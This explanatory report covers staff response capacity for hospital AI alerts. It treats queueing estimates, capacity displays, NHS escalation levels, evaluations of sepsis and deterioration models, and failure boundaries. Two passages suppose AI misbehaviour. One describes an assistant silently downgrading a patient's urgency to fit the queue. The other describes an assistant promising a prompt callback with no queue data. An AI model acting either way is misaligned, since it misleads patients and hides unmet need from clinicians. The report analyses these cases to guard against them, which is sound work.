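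Staffing research partly addresses response capacity. *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (2026) uses predicted risk and its uncertainty to decide how many staff an intensive care unit should call in, allowing for the delay before they arrive. In tests on real patient records, this reduced shortages compared with simpler rules. According to the paper, however, the method treats staff as interchangeable and ignores how sick each patient is and which nurse already knows them, details that determine whether a person on the rota can answer an alert.

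Researchers have also studied strain on real wards, defined as a mismatch between a ward's resources and its patients' needs. *A data-driven analysis of ward capacity strain metrics that predict clinical outcomes* (2023) criticises earlier definitions as too narrow. The study tested many candidate measures in five hospitals to find those that predicted death or discharge destination among patients who had survived acute respiratory failure and moved from intensive care to a ward. Such measures could warn a hospital that a ward is stretched, but they do not convert directly into the number of alerts per hour that staff can absorb.

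A hospital could better estimate how many alerts its staff can absorb by running the model silently for a few weeks, recording when each alert would have appeared without showing it to anyone. At a sample of those times, an observer on the ward would note who was qualified to respond, who could have left their task, and how long a response to a similar patient took. The trial would provide the inputs for Erlang's formula (the arrival rate, the handling time and the number of free staff) and show how much the alerts cluster. The observer would have to watch the work rather than ask staff about it, because spare capacity can be hidden, as Cook and Rasmussen described.

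## Showing staff capacity and escalation limits to users

On the hypothetical ward, the screen showed the alert for bed 14 but not that nobody was free to answer it. If the hospital's night manager had seen that, she could have sent someone from another ward.

A capacity display can show who is on duty, how many escalations are open and how long a new one will probably wait. It can also show the escalation limit, meaning the load or waiting time beyond which nobody can expect a timely response. Viewers need different parts of this information because they can act on it in different ways.

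| Viewer | Most useful information | What the viewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ward clinician | Who is free now, and whether a colleague has taken the case | Phone someone else, or stay with the patient |
| Patient | When to expect a person, and what to do if nobody comes | Wait, ring another service or call an ambulance |
| Manager | Open escalations and waits on every ward, set against the limit | Move staff, call in more or slow admissions |
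| AI system | The current queue, and the age of that figure | Change its message, or send the case to another team |

Knowing that the hospital is 94% full does not help a patient. An AI system can use a queue figure within seconds, but only if its developers have connected it to the queue.

### Live counts, staffing plans and acknowledgements

A rota lists who should be at work, while a live measure records what those people are doing now, and the two can differ widely. Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed hospital in northern England, has a command centre where managers and senior nurses direct beds and patient movements from shared screens. *Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues, 2024) reports on 72 hours of observation there. On one occasion, a senior nurse phoned round for a doctor to see an older patient who had waited seven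 hours in the emergency department. She learned that there was no consultant that day and that the registrar, a more junior specialist, was busy in ear, nose and throat, although a rota would have shown the registrar as available.

She could not have found out from the screens either, because none of their nine panels, called tiles, counted free staff. The tiles covered matters such as free beds, transfers, outstanding discharge tasks and deteriorating patients.

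A display also has to distinguish an escalation that software has sent from one that a person has acknowledged. If a display had marked the unanswered alert for bed 14 as "escalated", that patient would have looked the same as one whose nurse was already on her way. An acknowledgement is more useful with a name and a time, such as "Priya, by 03:00", because staff can press a button just to silence an alert.

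### A promised call at 3 a.m.

In another invented case, a man who came home four days ago after a hip replacement writes to his hospital's AI assistant at 3 a.m. that his dressing has soaked through. The hospital's protocol requires a nurse to speak to him within an hour. One nurse takes all the night calls, which average 15 minutes each. The assistant replies, "A nurse will call you shortly."

That reply is a guess because the assistant has no access to the nurse's queue. The table shows how much the queue matters, assuming that the conditions for Erlang's formula hold and that the nurse takes calls in order.

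| People ahead, including the one on the phone | Mean wait | Chance of waiting over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 2% |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 9% |
| 3 | 45 minutes | 24% |
| 4 | 60 minutes | 43% |
| 6 | 90 minutes | 79% |

With *n* people ahead, the man waits over an hour if the nurse finishes fewer than *n* calls in that hour. She finishes four on average, so the probability is:

P(wait over an hour) = e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 4²/2! + … + 4ⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!)

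With two people ahead, this is 0.0183 × 5, or 9%. If the hospital allows at most one caller in ten to wait over an hour, its escalation limit is two people ahead. With three ahead, nearly a quarter of callers would wait over an hour, even though the mean wait is only 45 minutes. The assistant should therefore give a time by which most callers hear from the nurse rather than the average wait.

Every message should open with the same warning, however long the queue is: "If the wound is bleeding heavily, or you feel faint or breathless, ring 999 now." The rest of the message depends on what the assistant can read.

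| State | Message |
|---|---|
| No information about the queue, or a figure more than ten minutes old | "We have sent your message to the night nurse. We cannot tell when she will ring. If you have heard nothing by 3.30, ring NHS 111." |
| Two or fewer ahead, and the nurse has not acknowledged | "We have sent your message to the night nurse, who has not read it yet. Most people at this point in the queue get a call by 4.00. If you have heard nothing by then, ring NHS 111." |
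| The nurse has acknowledged | "Nurse Amina Khan has read your message and plans to ring you by 3.45. If she has not rung by 4.00, ring NHS 111." |
| Three or more ahead, and the nurse has not acknowledged | "The night nurse may not be able to ring you within the hour, and you should not wait longer than that. Please ring NHS 111 now. We have kept your place in her queue." |

In the last state, the assistant should also warn the night manager, because a man in pain at 3 a.m. may not make the second call.

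NHS 111, England's health advice line, can also have a queue. NHS England's *Integrated operational pressures escalation levels (OPEL) framework 2024 to 2026* requires each provider of the line to report how long callers wait for a clinician to ring back, and how many cases are outstanding for each clinician currently scheduled. These are close to the figures the assistant needs before it sends anyone there, although the second is again based on planned rather than actual staffing. If several hospitals' assistants diverted callers to NHS 111 on the same busy night, they would only move the queue there.

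### The argument for visible capacity

The argument that showing capacity makes care safer has four premises:

1. A hospital can measure its response capacity.
2. The measure is honest.
3. The person or system that sees it can act on it.
4. Acting on it does not deny patients care they need.

If all four hold and somebody looks at the display, more escalations should reach a person in time. If the third fails, the display is useless, and if the second or fourth fails, it can be harmful.

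### Measuring capacity hour by hour

Emergency departments have worked on this longest. *Emergency Department Crowding* describes a crowding score that includes a staffing ratio, which is the number of patients arriving each hour divided by the number the doctors on duty can see in an hour. If 12 patients arrive in an hour and four doctors can each see two, the ratio is 1.5. Under this score, a ratio above 1.5 is a sign of understaffing.

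This ratio equals the share of nurses' time in use in the earlier queueing example, where waits were already long at 0.94. A department can cope with a short peak above 1, but if it reacts only above 1.5, its queue may have been growing for hours. The whole score also agreed poorly with staff's sense of how crowded the department was.

Swedish researchers started from the staff's judgement instead. In *Skåne Emergency Department Assessment of Patient Load (SEAL)*, Wretborn, Khoshnood and colleagues (2015) had the head nurse and a physician at five departments rate the workload from 1 to 6 at random times over three weeks. Across 233 moments, four figures in the computerised patient log tracked the ratings: hours patients had spent in the department, occupancy, the wait for a doctor, and the share of high-priority patients. Researchers then adapted the SEAL score to data that more Swedish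 hospitals could supply. *Validation of the modified Skåne emergency department assessment of patient load (mSEAL)* describes a test of the adapted score at four departments where all clinical staff rated their workload five times a day.

Software can therefore estimate from existing records how stretched a department feels, but the patient log doesn't show whether a particular nurse can leave her patient.

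England's national measure, OPEL, doesn't include staffing either. Each hospital with a major emergency department scores itself on ten parameters, which cover ambulance handovers, emergency department delays, bed occupancy, discharges and beds closed by infection. NHS England's *Appendix B* (2024) gives each parameter 0 to 3 points and rescales the total to a score out of 100, which puts the hospital at one of four levels. Level 4, the highest, starts above 70. A hospital could lose a third of its night nurses without any change in its score until patients began to wait.

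Several parameters are also calculated from midnight, which makes them less sensitive to changes late in the day. Suppose 40 ambulance handovers average 14 minutes, and then ten in the evening take 70 minutes each. The average since midnight is about 25 minutes, which scores 1 point, whereas the ten evening handovers alone would score 3.

Hospitals must complete an assessment at least once a day, by 10 a.m., and more often as pressure rises. That is reasonable for regional managers who compare hospitals, but far too slow for an assistant that has to determine whether a nurse is free at 3 a.m.

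### Stale figures and defensive ones

Any capacity display should show how old its figures are. When an OPEL figure is missing, NHS England tells hospitals to resubmit the last known value, because a blank would make the pressure look lower than it is. This is sensible for a national total, but on a ward screen it would present an old number as a current one.

*Effect of a hospital command centre on patient safety* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Bradford screens refreshed every three minutes. The data came from records that ward staff entered during their normal work, so a newly refreshed screen could still show old information. At one meeting that Johnson and colleagues describe, a senior clinician found 24 patients whose expected discharge date had passed and 62 with no date, and concluded that the bed-capacity tile could not be accurate. Command centre staff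 constantly phoned wards for current numbers.

Staff cause other errors to protect themselves, as when they hide beds in hospitals that have gone solid. At Bradford, a senior nurse who saw a free bed on the screen might ring the ward to ask why nobody had used it. Some front-line staff came to feel monitored and feared unwelcome interventions from the centre, and the evaluation links this to the difficulty of keeping records up to date. Staff would probably react more strongly to a display of free nurses, since a nurse who marks herself as free may be sent to another ward within minutes.

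When a ward refused a patient because its existing patients were too sick, the command centre's staff checked the deterioration tile. If only one patient there had a worrying score, they asked whether the real difficulty was washing, feeding and lifting, so that they could decide whether to send a registered nurse or a healthcare assistant. Staff could use the tile to challenge the ward's claim, but wards also sometimes benefited from being honest, because an accurate description of their difficulty could get them the right kind of help.

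Managers' summaries are open to the same doubts. *Demonstration of a Fair Level of Agreement Between Escalation Scores* (2019) compared the escalation scores that hospital managers reported with routine hospital data and found only fair agreement. NHS England has since tied escalation levels to fixed parameters, which leaves managers less room for judgement but can't ensure that the figures they enter are right.

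### Who can act on a capacity display

NHS England's *Appendix F* (2024) lists what hospitals should do at each of the four OPEL levels. Even at the lowest level, the site operations team is supposed to address the specific causes of any rising pressure. A ward nurse has much less power, and if she cannot summon anyone, a display showing that nobody is free only confirms what she already knew.

Evidence about which actions work is most limited when hospitals are under the most pressure. In the parliamentary answer *Hospitals*, health minister Karin Smyth (2026) said that NHS England does not centrally record every action hospitals take beyond the level 4 threshold. NHS England therefore has no complete national record it can use to learn which actions helped.

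Pressure to meet targets may also lead viewers to act on a display for the wrong reason. Williams (2011), in *Developing a System Resilience Approach to the Improvement of Patient Safety*, studied two NHS hospitals in winter and added a fourth boundary, failure to meet government targets, to Rasmussen's three. In the Bradford command centre, an observer heard a senior nurse urging someone to move a patient who was about to breach an 18-hour limit on waiting for a bed. The patient nearest a breach is not always the sickest, so a screen that highlights breaches may draw staff away from the person who needs them most.

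Early reports of command centres were encouraging. For example, Johns Hopkins Hospital in the United States cut the time taken to allocate a bed to an emergency patient by 3.5 hours. Mebrahtu and colleagues caution that such results did not come from systematic studies, and the findings of their own evaluation were less encouraging. They compared Bradford with a neighbouring hospital trust from January 2018 to August 2021, a period that included the launch of a patient-flow programme, the installation of the screens and the opening of the full command centre.

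Estimated weekly mortality among Bradford's emergency admissions was 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points lower in each later phase than before the programme. At the neighbouring trust it was 1.3 to 3.1 points lower. The 2.5-point figure exceeds Bradford's starting rate of 1.5%, so it must be a departure from a projected trend rather than a literal fall in deaths. Readmissions within 72 hours improved at Bradford relative to its neighbour, but Bradford's rate had already dropped from 8.2% to 6.8% before the first screen went live. When the researchers modelled the technology alone, they found no significant effect on mortality, readmissions or sepsis after surgery.

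The screens may still have been useful despite these results. The pandemic arrived within months of the centre's opening, and the evaluators learned late that the comparison site had copied parts of Bradford's approach. Staff valued the centre and credited its benefits more to how they had adapted to the technology than to the technology itself. But Bradford's screens showed beds and patients, so the results are at best indirect evidence about showing which staff are free to respond.

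### When scarcity changes what patients receive

The best evidence on the fourth premise comes from Stelfox and colleagues (2012), who studied 3,494 adults in three hospitals in Calgary, Alberta. These patients suddenly deteriorated on a ward between 2007 and 2009 and needed the medical emergency team. The researchers compared what happened to them according to how many intensive care beds were free at the time. *Does space make waste?* (Mery and Kahn, 2013) gives the percentages.

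| Outcome | No beds free | More than two beds free |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to intensive care within two hours | 11.6% | 21.4% |
| Given a breathing tube | 4.4% | 10.1% |
| Goals of care changed to comfort | 14.9% | 8.5% |

Hospital mortality was 32% to 34% regardless of how many beds were free. After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors and hospitals, a change in the goals of care was about 90% more likely when no beds were free (95% confidence interval 25% to 188%). The adjusted fall in admissions was 33%, but the confidence interval ranged from a 57% fall to a 5% rise. The evidence for a fall in admissions is therefore weaker than it looks from the raw percentages, although the trend across all levels of bed availability was statistically significant.

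Mery and Kahn infer from the flat mortality that intensive care only delayed death for some patients. If so, the shortage of beds led doctors to avoid treatment that would not have saved those patients. The critics object that a decision for comfort care should depend on the patient's wishes and illness, not on whether a bed is free. If doctors would have offered intensive care had more beds been free, the shortage influenced the decision. Hospital mortality also doesn't measure whether patients received the care they would have chosen.

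The study is limited as evidence about displays because it did not test one. Care varied with the scarcity of intensive care beds, presumably because clinicians knew about the scarcity. All three hospitals also belonged to one publicly funded system, and some very sick patients may have gone straight to intensive care when beds were plentiful, without a call to the emergency team.

An AI system with access to the queue could ration in the same way, and people would be less likely to notice. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, flagging fewer patients worked better when staff could make fewer checks. That makes good use of scarce time, but if the software lowers a patient's stated urgency to match the queue, neither the patient nor the nurse can tell that a shortage played a part.

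The assistant should therefore assess the patient's need first, then check the queue to decide where to send them. The man with the soaked dressing needs a call within an hour whether one person is ahead of him or six. A hospital can test this before launch by giving the assistant the same message with different queue lengths and checking that the urgency it assigns never changes. The hospital can also record each patient sent elsewhere because of the limit, so that managers see the unmet need as well as the shorter queue.

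## What early-warning systems show about response capacity

Hospitals have run early-warning systems for years on hundreds of thousands of patients, which makes these systems a good way to compare capacity calculations with practice. Researchers have published a great deal on how accurately the systems predict deterioration and somewhat less on how many alerts they produce, but have seldom recorded whether anyone was free to respond.

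### From score to treatment

An early-warning model helps a patient only if five steps follow one another, and a shortage can interrupt any of them.

| Step | What happens | What can run short |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Software estimates the patient's risk, often every 15 minutes | Staff to take observations and draw blood |
| Threshold | The score crosses a level that the hospital has chosen | Staff time, which limits how many patients the hospital can usefully flag |
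| Alert | A message reaches a person | Attention, if many other messages arrive |
| Response | That person reads the record and examines the patient | Qualified staff who can leave their present task |
| Treatment | The patient gets antibiotics, fluids or a move to intensive care | Prescribers, pharmacists and beds |

Early-warning systems depend on staff to produce a reliable score as well as to respond to it. Epic's current model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless the laboratory has returned a complete blood count. For this reason, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A hospital that is slow to draw and test blood therefore gets fewer usable predictions from the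 same software.

Researchers call the earlier steps identification and the later ones response. Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* that identification has been studied far more. They used data on 3,995 ward patients whom an early-warning score had flagged and whose charts physicians had then read. Of these, 2,480 had truly deteriorated, and a sizeable fraction of them had not yet received the treatment they needed when the score rose.

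A fast response to an alert can also be wrong. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a sepsis alert at a Nevada hospital for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse followed the protocol and told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and refused, because her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid and it might fill her lungs. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. A hospital that measured only the time from alert to fluids would count Hart's refusal as a delay, so response capacity has to include enough time at the bedside for staff to disagree with an alert.

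### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The COVID-19 pandemic soon tested how many alerts their staff could handle. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts in four health systems, allowing at most one per patient per day. Three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and the model produced 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. Patient numbers fell by 35% while alerts rose by 43%.

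The count did not include staff. If staffing had fallen in line with patient numbers, each nurse would have faced about 2.2 times as many alerts as before. Even if staffing had not changed, responses could have been much slower. In the earlier queueing example, where three nurses handle six escalations an hour, a 43% rise in escalations would increase the long-run mean wait from 9 minutes to more than two hours.

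The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many. Nobody had shown that the alerts had become less accurate, and Wong and colleagues did not assess accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have warranted an alert. Wong and colleagues note that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when resources are short, and that responses designed for bacterial sepsis may not have suited patients with COVID-19. Michigan's decision therefore makes sense as a judgement about response capacity, whatever the model's accuracy.

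According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and found that it did poorly at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

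Much of the difference came from timing. The University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. An alert about a patient the doctor is already treating can be correct, but it takes up staff attention without giving them anything new to do.

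Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones, and a hospital can retune it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the original.

The second version is more accurate. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026, its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. Two other teams ran it silently, without showing clinicians the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did so at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*), and Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did so at three hospitals near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

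| Evaluation | Patient encounters | AUC | Patients flagged for each one with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, in live use | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 4–8 |
| Dutta and colleagues, silent | 198,494 | 0.85–0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis | 9 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, silent and not retuned | 31,951 | 0.86 | 7 |

Nurse managers can use the published figures to estimate how many alerts to expect on a shift, which these ratios alone do not show. At Michigan, a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases would have flagged about 800 patients with sepsis and 5,300 without it over four months. That is about 50 newly flagged patients a day, seven of whom had sepsis. If each check took 20 minutes, as in the queueing example, the hospital would need about 17 hours of nursing time a day. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold that caught 82% of cases would have flagged about 250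 patients a day across the nine hospitals.

Those estimates count each patient once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. When Wong and colleagues counted individual predictions in the 2026 study, they found that staff would have had to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came within 12 hours of sepsis. The per-patient estimates suit a hospital that keeps a flagged patient on a watchlist for the whole stay, while the per-alert figures are a better fit if every alert interrupts a nurse.

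The alerts are also more frequent early on. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, 13.6% of predictions in a patient's first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Much of the work of responding would therefore fall on staff who are still admitting the patient.

Hospitals often reduce repeat alerts by silencing a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this and calculated that an eight-hour silence would substantially reduce the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same silence, the AUC across individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that many patients who later develop sepsis set off a false alarm early in their stay, and that the silence then hides the alert that would have been useful.

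The study is a preprint from one health system that had not retuned the model, so the loss may be smaller elsewhere. It is still a good reason to test a silencing rule on past records before using it, because alert volume alone would show the benefit to staff but not any harm to patients.

All three evaluations measured accuracy and, to varying degrees, the number of alerts. None tested whether patients fared better, and the two silent evaluations could not have, because nobody saw the alerts.

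### Nurses between the model and the ward

A hospital can also change who receives the alerts. Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor, which runs in its Northern California hospitals, sends them first to nurses who work away from the wards. These nurses review the records of flagged patients, then pass their findings to the hospital's rapid-response team, which goes to any ward where a patient is deteriorating (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020). *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management*, a systematic review, reports that the programme covered 21 hospitals and used a model with 99 variables.

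Having a remote nurse screen alerts first can save ward nurses time. In an invented example, a model flags 50 patients a day, and a ward nurse needs 20 minutes to check each one, for a total of nearly 17 hours. If a remote nurse can review each record in five minutes and dismiss 30 of the 50, the remote reviews take about four hours and the remaining ward checks take less than seven. However, each patient who needs help now waits in two queues, and the remote nurse may dismiss someone who is ill.

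Centralising the reviews also makes better use of staff. By the earlier half-hour standard, three reviewers working alone at separate hospitals could accept a total of 2.7 escalations an hour, compared with about six if they shared a queue in one office. However, a surge at one hospital would then delay reviews at the other two, the kind of coupling Cook and Rasmussen warned about.

Escobar and colleagues compared patients who reached the alert threshold in hospitals with and without Kaiser's early-warning programme. HealthDay (2020) reports that the programme was associated with lower mortality. Kaiser introduced the model, the remote nurses and the link to rapid-response teams together, so the comparison measures their combined effect.

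Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid-response team at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, gave a less favourable account. He told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a centralised monitoring team are false, and that hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every one, which takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that decisions remain with care teams and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its systems. The magazine does not name the system, and Mitchell's figure is one person's estimate. If it is about right, the alerts that reach him are much more reliable than unfiltered sepsis alerts, but checking them still takes more time than his colleagues can easily spare.

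Duke University Hospital assigned nurses on its rapid-response team to monitor its sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, and telephone emergency department doctors about high-risk patients. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins found that the nurses were doing work nobody had planned. The nurses looked through the record before calling, chose a moment when the doctor was likely to listen, and worked out how to raise a concern about a patient they had not examined themselves. Elish and Watkins call this repair work because it made the tool fit a department whose habits and hierarchy the designers had not fully allowed for.

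Multiplying the number of calls by their average length to estimate capacity leaves out the preparation and follow-up. A manager who relied on that estimate might give the nurses other duties and leave them too little time for the work that made doctors act on the calls.

The software has since performed well outside Duke. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 encounters at four sites of a community health system and found AUCs of 0.906 to 0.960. They measured only accuracy. A hospital that buys the model would still have to find nurses to make the calls.

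### CONCERN, Stanford and Duke

The strongest recent result comes from CONCERN, an early-warning system that Columbia University researchers tested in a year-long cluster-randomised trial, which randomised hospital units instead of individual patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that, among over 60,000 patients, those monitored by CONCERN had a more than 35% lower risk of death and left hospital more than half a day sooner. They were also about 25% more likely to be moved to intensive care.

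Each hour, CONCERN gives patients a green, yellow or red score based on patterns in what nurses do. For example, a nurse who checks vital signs every two hours when the ward requires them every six has probably noticed something wrong. The score appears in the patient list that nurses and prescribers already use (Rossetti, 2024, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*). This avoids paging anyone, but a busy clinician can overlook the score.

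When a ward is full, CONCERN could lose the signal it relies on, because nurses with no time to spare will drop the extra checks first. The trial did not test this. The increase in transfers suggests that part of the benefit depends on free intensive care beds, which a hospital that has gone solid does not have.

The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests, unplanned moves to intensive care and readmissions as outcomes, but not response time, staffing or alert load. Many patients moved between units during their stay, so the researchers dropped a planned unit-level analysis and compared individual patients. Some of those patients may have spent time on both intervention and control units, which would tend to make the two groups look more alike.

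Robert Gallo, Ron Li and colleagues describe Stanford Hospital's alert system in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024). When a patient's score on Epic's Deterioration Index reaches 65 out of 100, the nurse and doctor both receive an alert with instructions to meet and work through a checklist.

The team evaluated the system with a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above a threshold with patients just below it. Patients who score 66 are usually much like those who score 64, so a sharp difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert. In *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration to boost patient care*, Armitage (2024) reports a 10.4% decrease in deterioration events among 963 patients near the threshold, but does not state whether the decrease is relative or in percentage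 points. The system had run for almost 10,000 patients, and the estimate is weak evidence about its effect on those with much higher or lower scores.

The model was mediocre. In Stanford's validation, about 20% of flagged patients deteriorated within 6 to 18 hours. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 362,926 encounters, found that Epic's Deterioration Index did worse than NEWS, a simple score that staff can calculate by hand. At its high-risk threshold, the Epic index gave a median warning of one hour, compared with eight hours for NEWS. Stanford's result therefore suggests that a mediocre model can help if it reliably prompts a useful conversation. Li makes a similar argument and describes better communication as a way to make a health system more resilient.

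The meeting also needs two people at once. If a nurse and a doctor are each free half the time, independently of each other, they are both free only a quarter of the time. Armitage reports concern about alert fatigue but gives no response times or staffing levels.

Published reports on Duke's newer system cover its alert load more than its effects. Duke's earlier automated alerts, based on NEWS, did not reduce deaths or unplanned transfers to intensive care, and they caused severe alarm fatigue among ward nurses. The replacement, a machine-learning model, went live in May 2025 on units for patients who need closer monitoring than an ordinary ward provides. It updates its estimate of each patient's risk every 20 minutes and pages the nurse in charge of a response team, who is not responsible for the patient's routine care.

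According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), the system had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays at Duke University Hospital by mid-April 2026. DIHI reports a rate of 8.7 pages a day, but its total averages about 12 a day over the whole period. A dedicated team could probably manage either rate. The nurses have also had the silent period after each page extended from four hours to six, and Tuttle and colleagues' simulation gives a reason to check what that change hides.

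Duke Regional, a smaller hospital in the same system, planned to base its thresholds partly on how much work its response nurses could take on. The plan applies the kind of matching that Chan and colleagues modelled. At a third hospital, Duke Raleigh, team leaders are comparing the number of pages with the number of notes nurses write afterwards. DIHI does not report response times or staffing levels, and its study of patient outcomes is still under way.

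UC Davis Health in California tried a chest sensor called BioButton on a bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that its alerts were vague and that nurses spotted the sickest patients sooner without it. The hospital stopped using it after about a year because the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitoring. Hospitals may never publish trials like this one in journals, which would make the published results look better than what hospitals generally experience.

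### Separating the model from the staff

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). But hospitals usually introduce alert systems along with training, a new protocol and sometimes new staff, any of which could help patients even if the model were poor.

A few studies come closer to isolating the effect of the response. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* (Westphal, Pereira and colleagues, 2018) followed a Brazilian hospital for ten years as it changed how it detected sepsis and who received the alerts. The median time from triage to diagnosis fell from 19 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours 40 minutes when staff searched for cases by hand, though that drop could have been due to chance. It fell to 2 hours 10 minutes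 when the system automatically alerted the hospital's telephone operators. The hospital later sent the alerts straight to nurses' mobile phones. Routing probably mattered a great deal, but the study included only 637 patients with sepsis, and much else about the hospital's care may have changed over the decade.

Other hospitals have added a responder at the same time as the alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients in which a sepsis flag also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Most of the larger studies lack such a direct measure of response time. But the comparison group had neither the flag nor the notification, so the pharmacist's contribution to the 42-minute reduction can't be separated from the flag's.

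Introducing the parts of a programme in stages would help separate their effects. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system* describes a programme that included an electronic alert and a sepsis response team. Its first phase, from September 2012 to March 2013, combined the alert with a standard set of treatment orders, staff education and weekly text messages to doctors, so even that phase did not test the alert alone.

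Using a model can itself also change how staff are assigned. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a scoping review, notes that nurses using CHARTwatch, a Canadian early-warning system, drew on its risk information when assigning patients to nurses. This may shift nursing time towards the sickest patients without changing the number of nurses, in which case a trial that recorded only headcount would miss the change.

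None of these studies varied the model and the staffing independently. A trial could do so by randomising wards to usual care, alerts alone, an extra response nurse alone, or both. If the extra nurse did as much good alone as with the alerts, the hospital would have no reason to buy the model. If the alerts worked only with the extra nurse, response capacity would be limiting their benefit. The trial would have to be large, because testing whether the nurse changes the effect of the alerts takes roughly four times as many patients as testing for an equally large effect of either one alone.

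A hospital that cannot run such a trial could still record, for each alert, when the system raised it, when a named person accepted it, when that person reached the patient, when treatment began, and how many qualified staff were free. Duke Raleigh's comparison of pages against notes is a modest start, since a page without a note may be one that nobody had time to answer.

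## What a failure boundary is and how to write one

A hospital that runs Epic's current sepsis model could set up the software to show no score until the patient's blood count arrives, and have a nurse assess the patient by hand in the meantime. Training nurses not to trust an early score without a blood count is another option, but it relies on them remembering this during a night shift.

Withholding the score is an example of a failure boundary, which is a stated, checkable condition beyond which an AI system must not continue its task alone. "Stated" means somebody wrote the condition down before the system went live. "Checkable" means the software or a person can tell during a shift whether the condition holds. "Use with caution in complex patients" is not checkable, because two nurses could disagree about who is complex. "Alone" means a clinician may still carry on with the system's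 help, for instance by asking to see the early score while knowing that a result is missing.

### Other limits that resemble failure boundaries

Developers and hospitals already set several limits on AI systems, and it is easy to take one of them for a failure boundary.

| Limit | What it sets | How a failure boundary differs |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The purpose, users and patients for which the developer offers the product | Intended use is a description, and software can keep running outside it |
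| Alert threshold | How high a patient's risk must be before staff get an alert | The threshold concerns the patient's condition, and a system that raises an alert is working normally |
| Content filter | Which words or topics the system may not accept or produce | A filter checks text and usually ends in a refusal, with nobody taking over |
| Operational design domain | All the conditions in which engineers designed a self-driving car to drive itself, such as dry motorways in daylight | The domain is the whole permitted area, while a failure boundary is one edge of it, with instructions for what happens there |

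A failure boundary most closely resembles the operational design domain of a self-driving car. Engineers who define this domain also plan how the car will reach a "minimal risk condition" when it leaves the domain, often by pulling over and stopping. Medical systems cannot always do the equivalent, because a patient's illness continues after the software stops.

### Six kinds of boundary

Failure boundaries differ in what they check.

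| Kind | What the check covers | Example of a condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Input quality | Whether the data are complete, readable and recent | The last blood pressure reading is six hours old |
| Patient population | Whether the patient belongs to a group on which developers tested the system | The patient is pregnant |
| Confidence | How sure the system is about this case | Two diagnoses are almost equally likely |
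| Authority to act | Whether the system has permission for the next step | The next step is a change of dose |
| Availability of a responder | Whether a qualified person can take over in time | Nobody has accepted the last urgent alert |
| Infrastructure | Whether the network, power, records and devices work | No data have arrived for five minutes |

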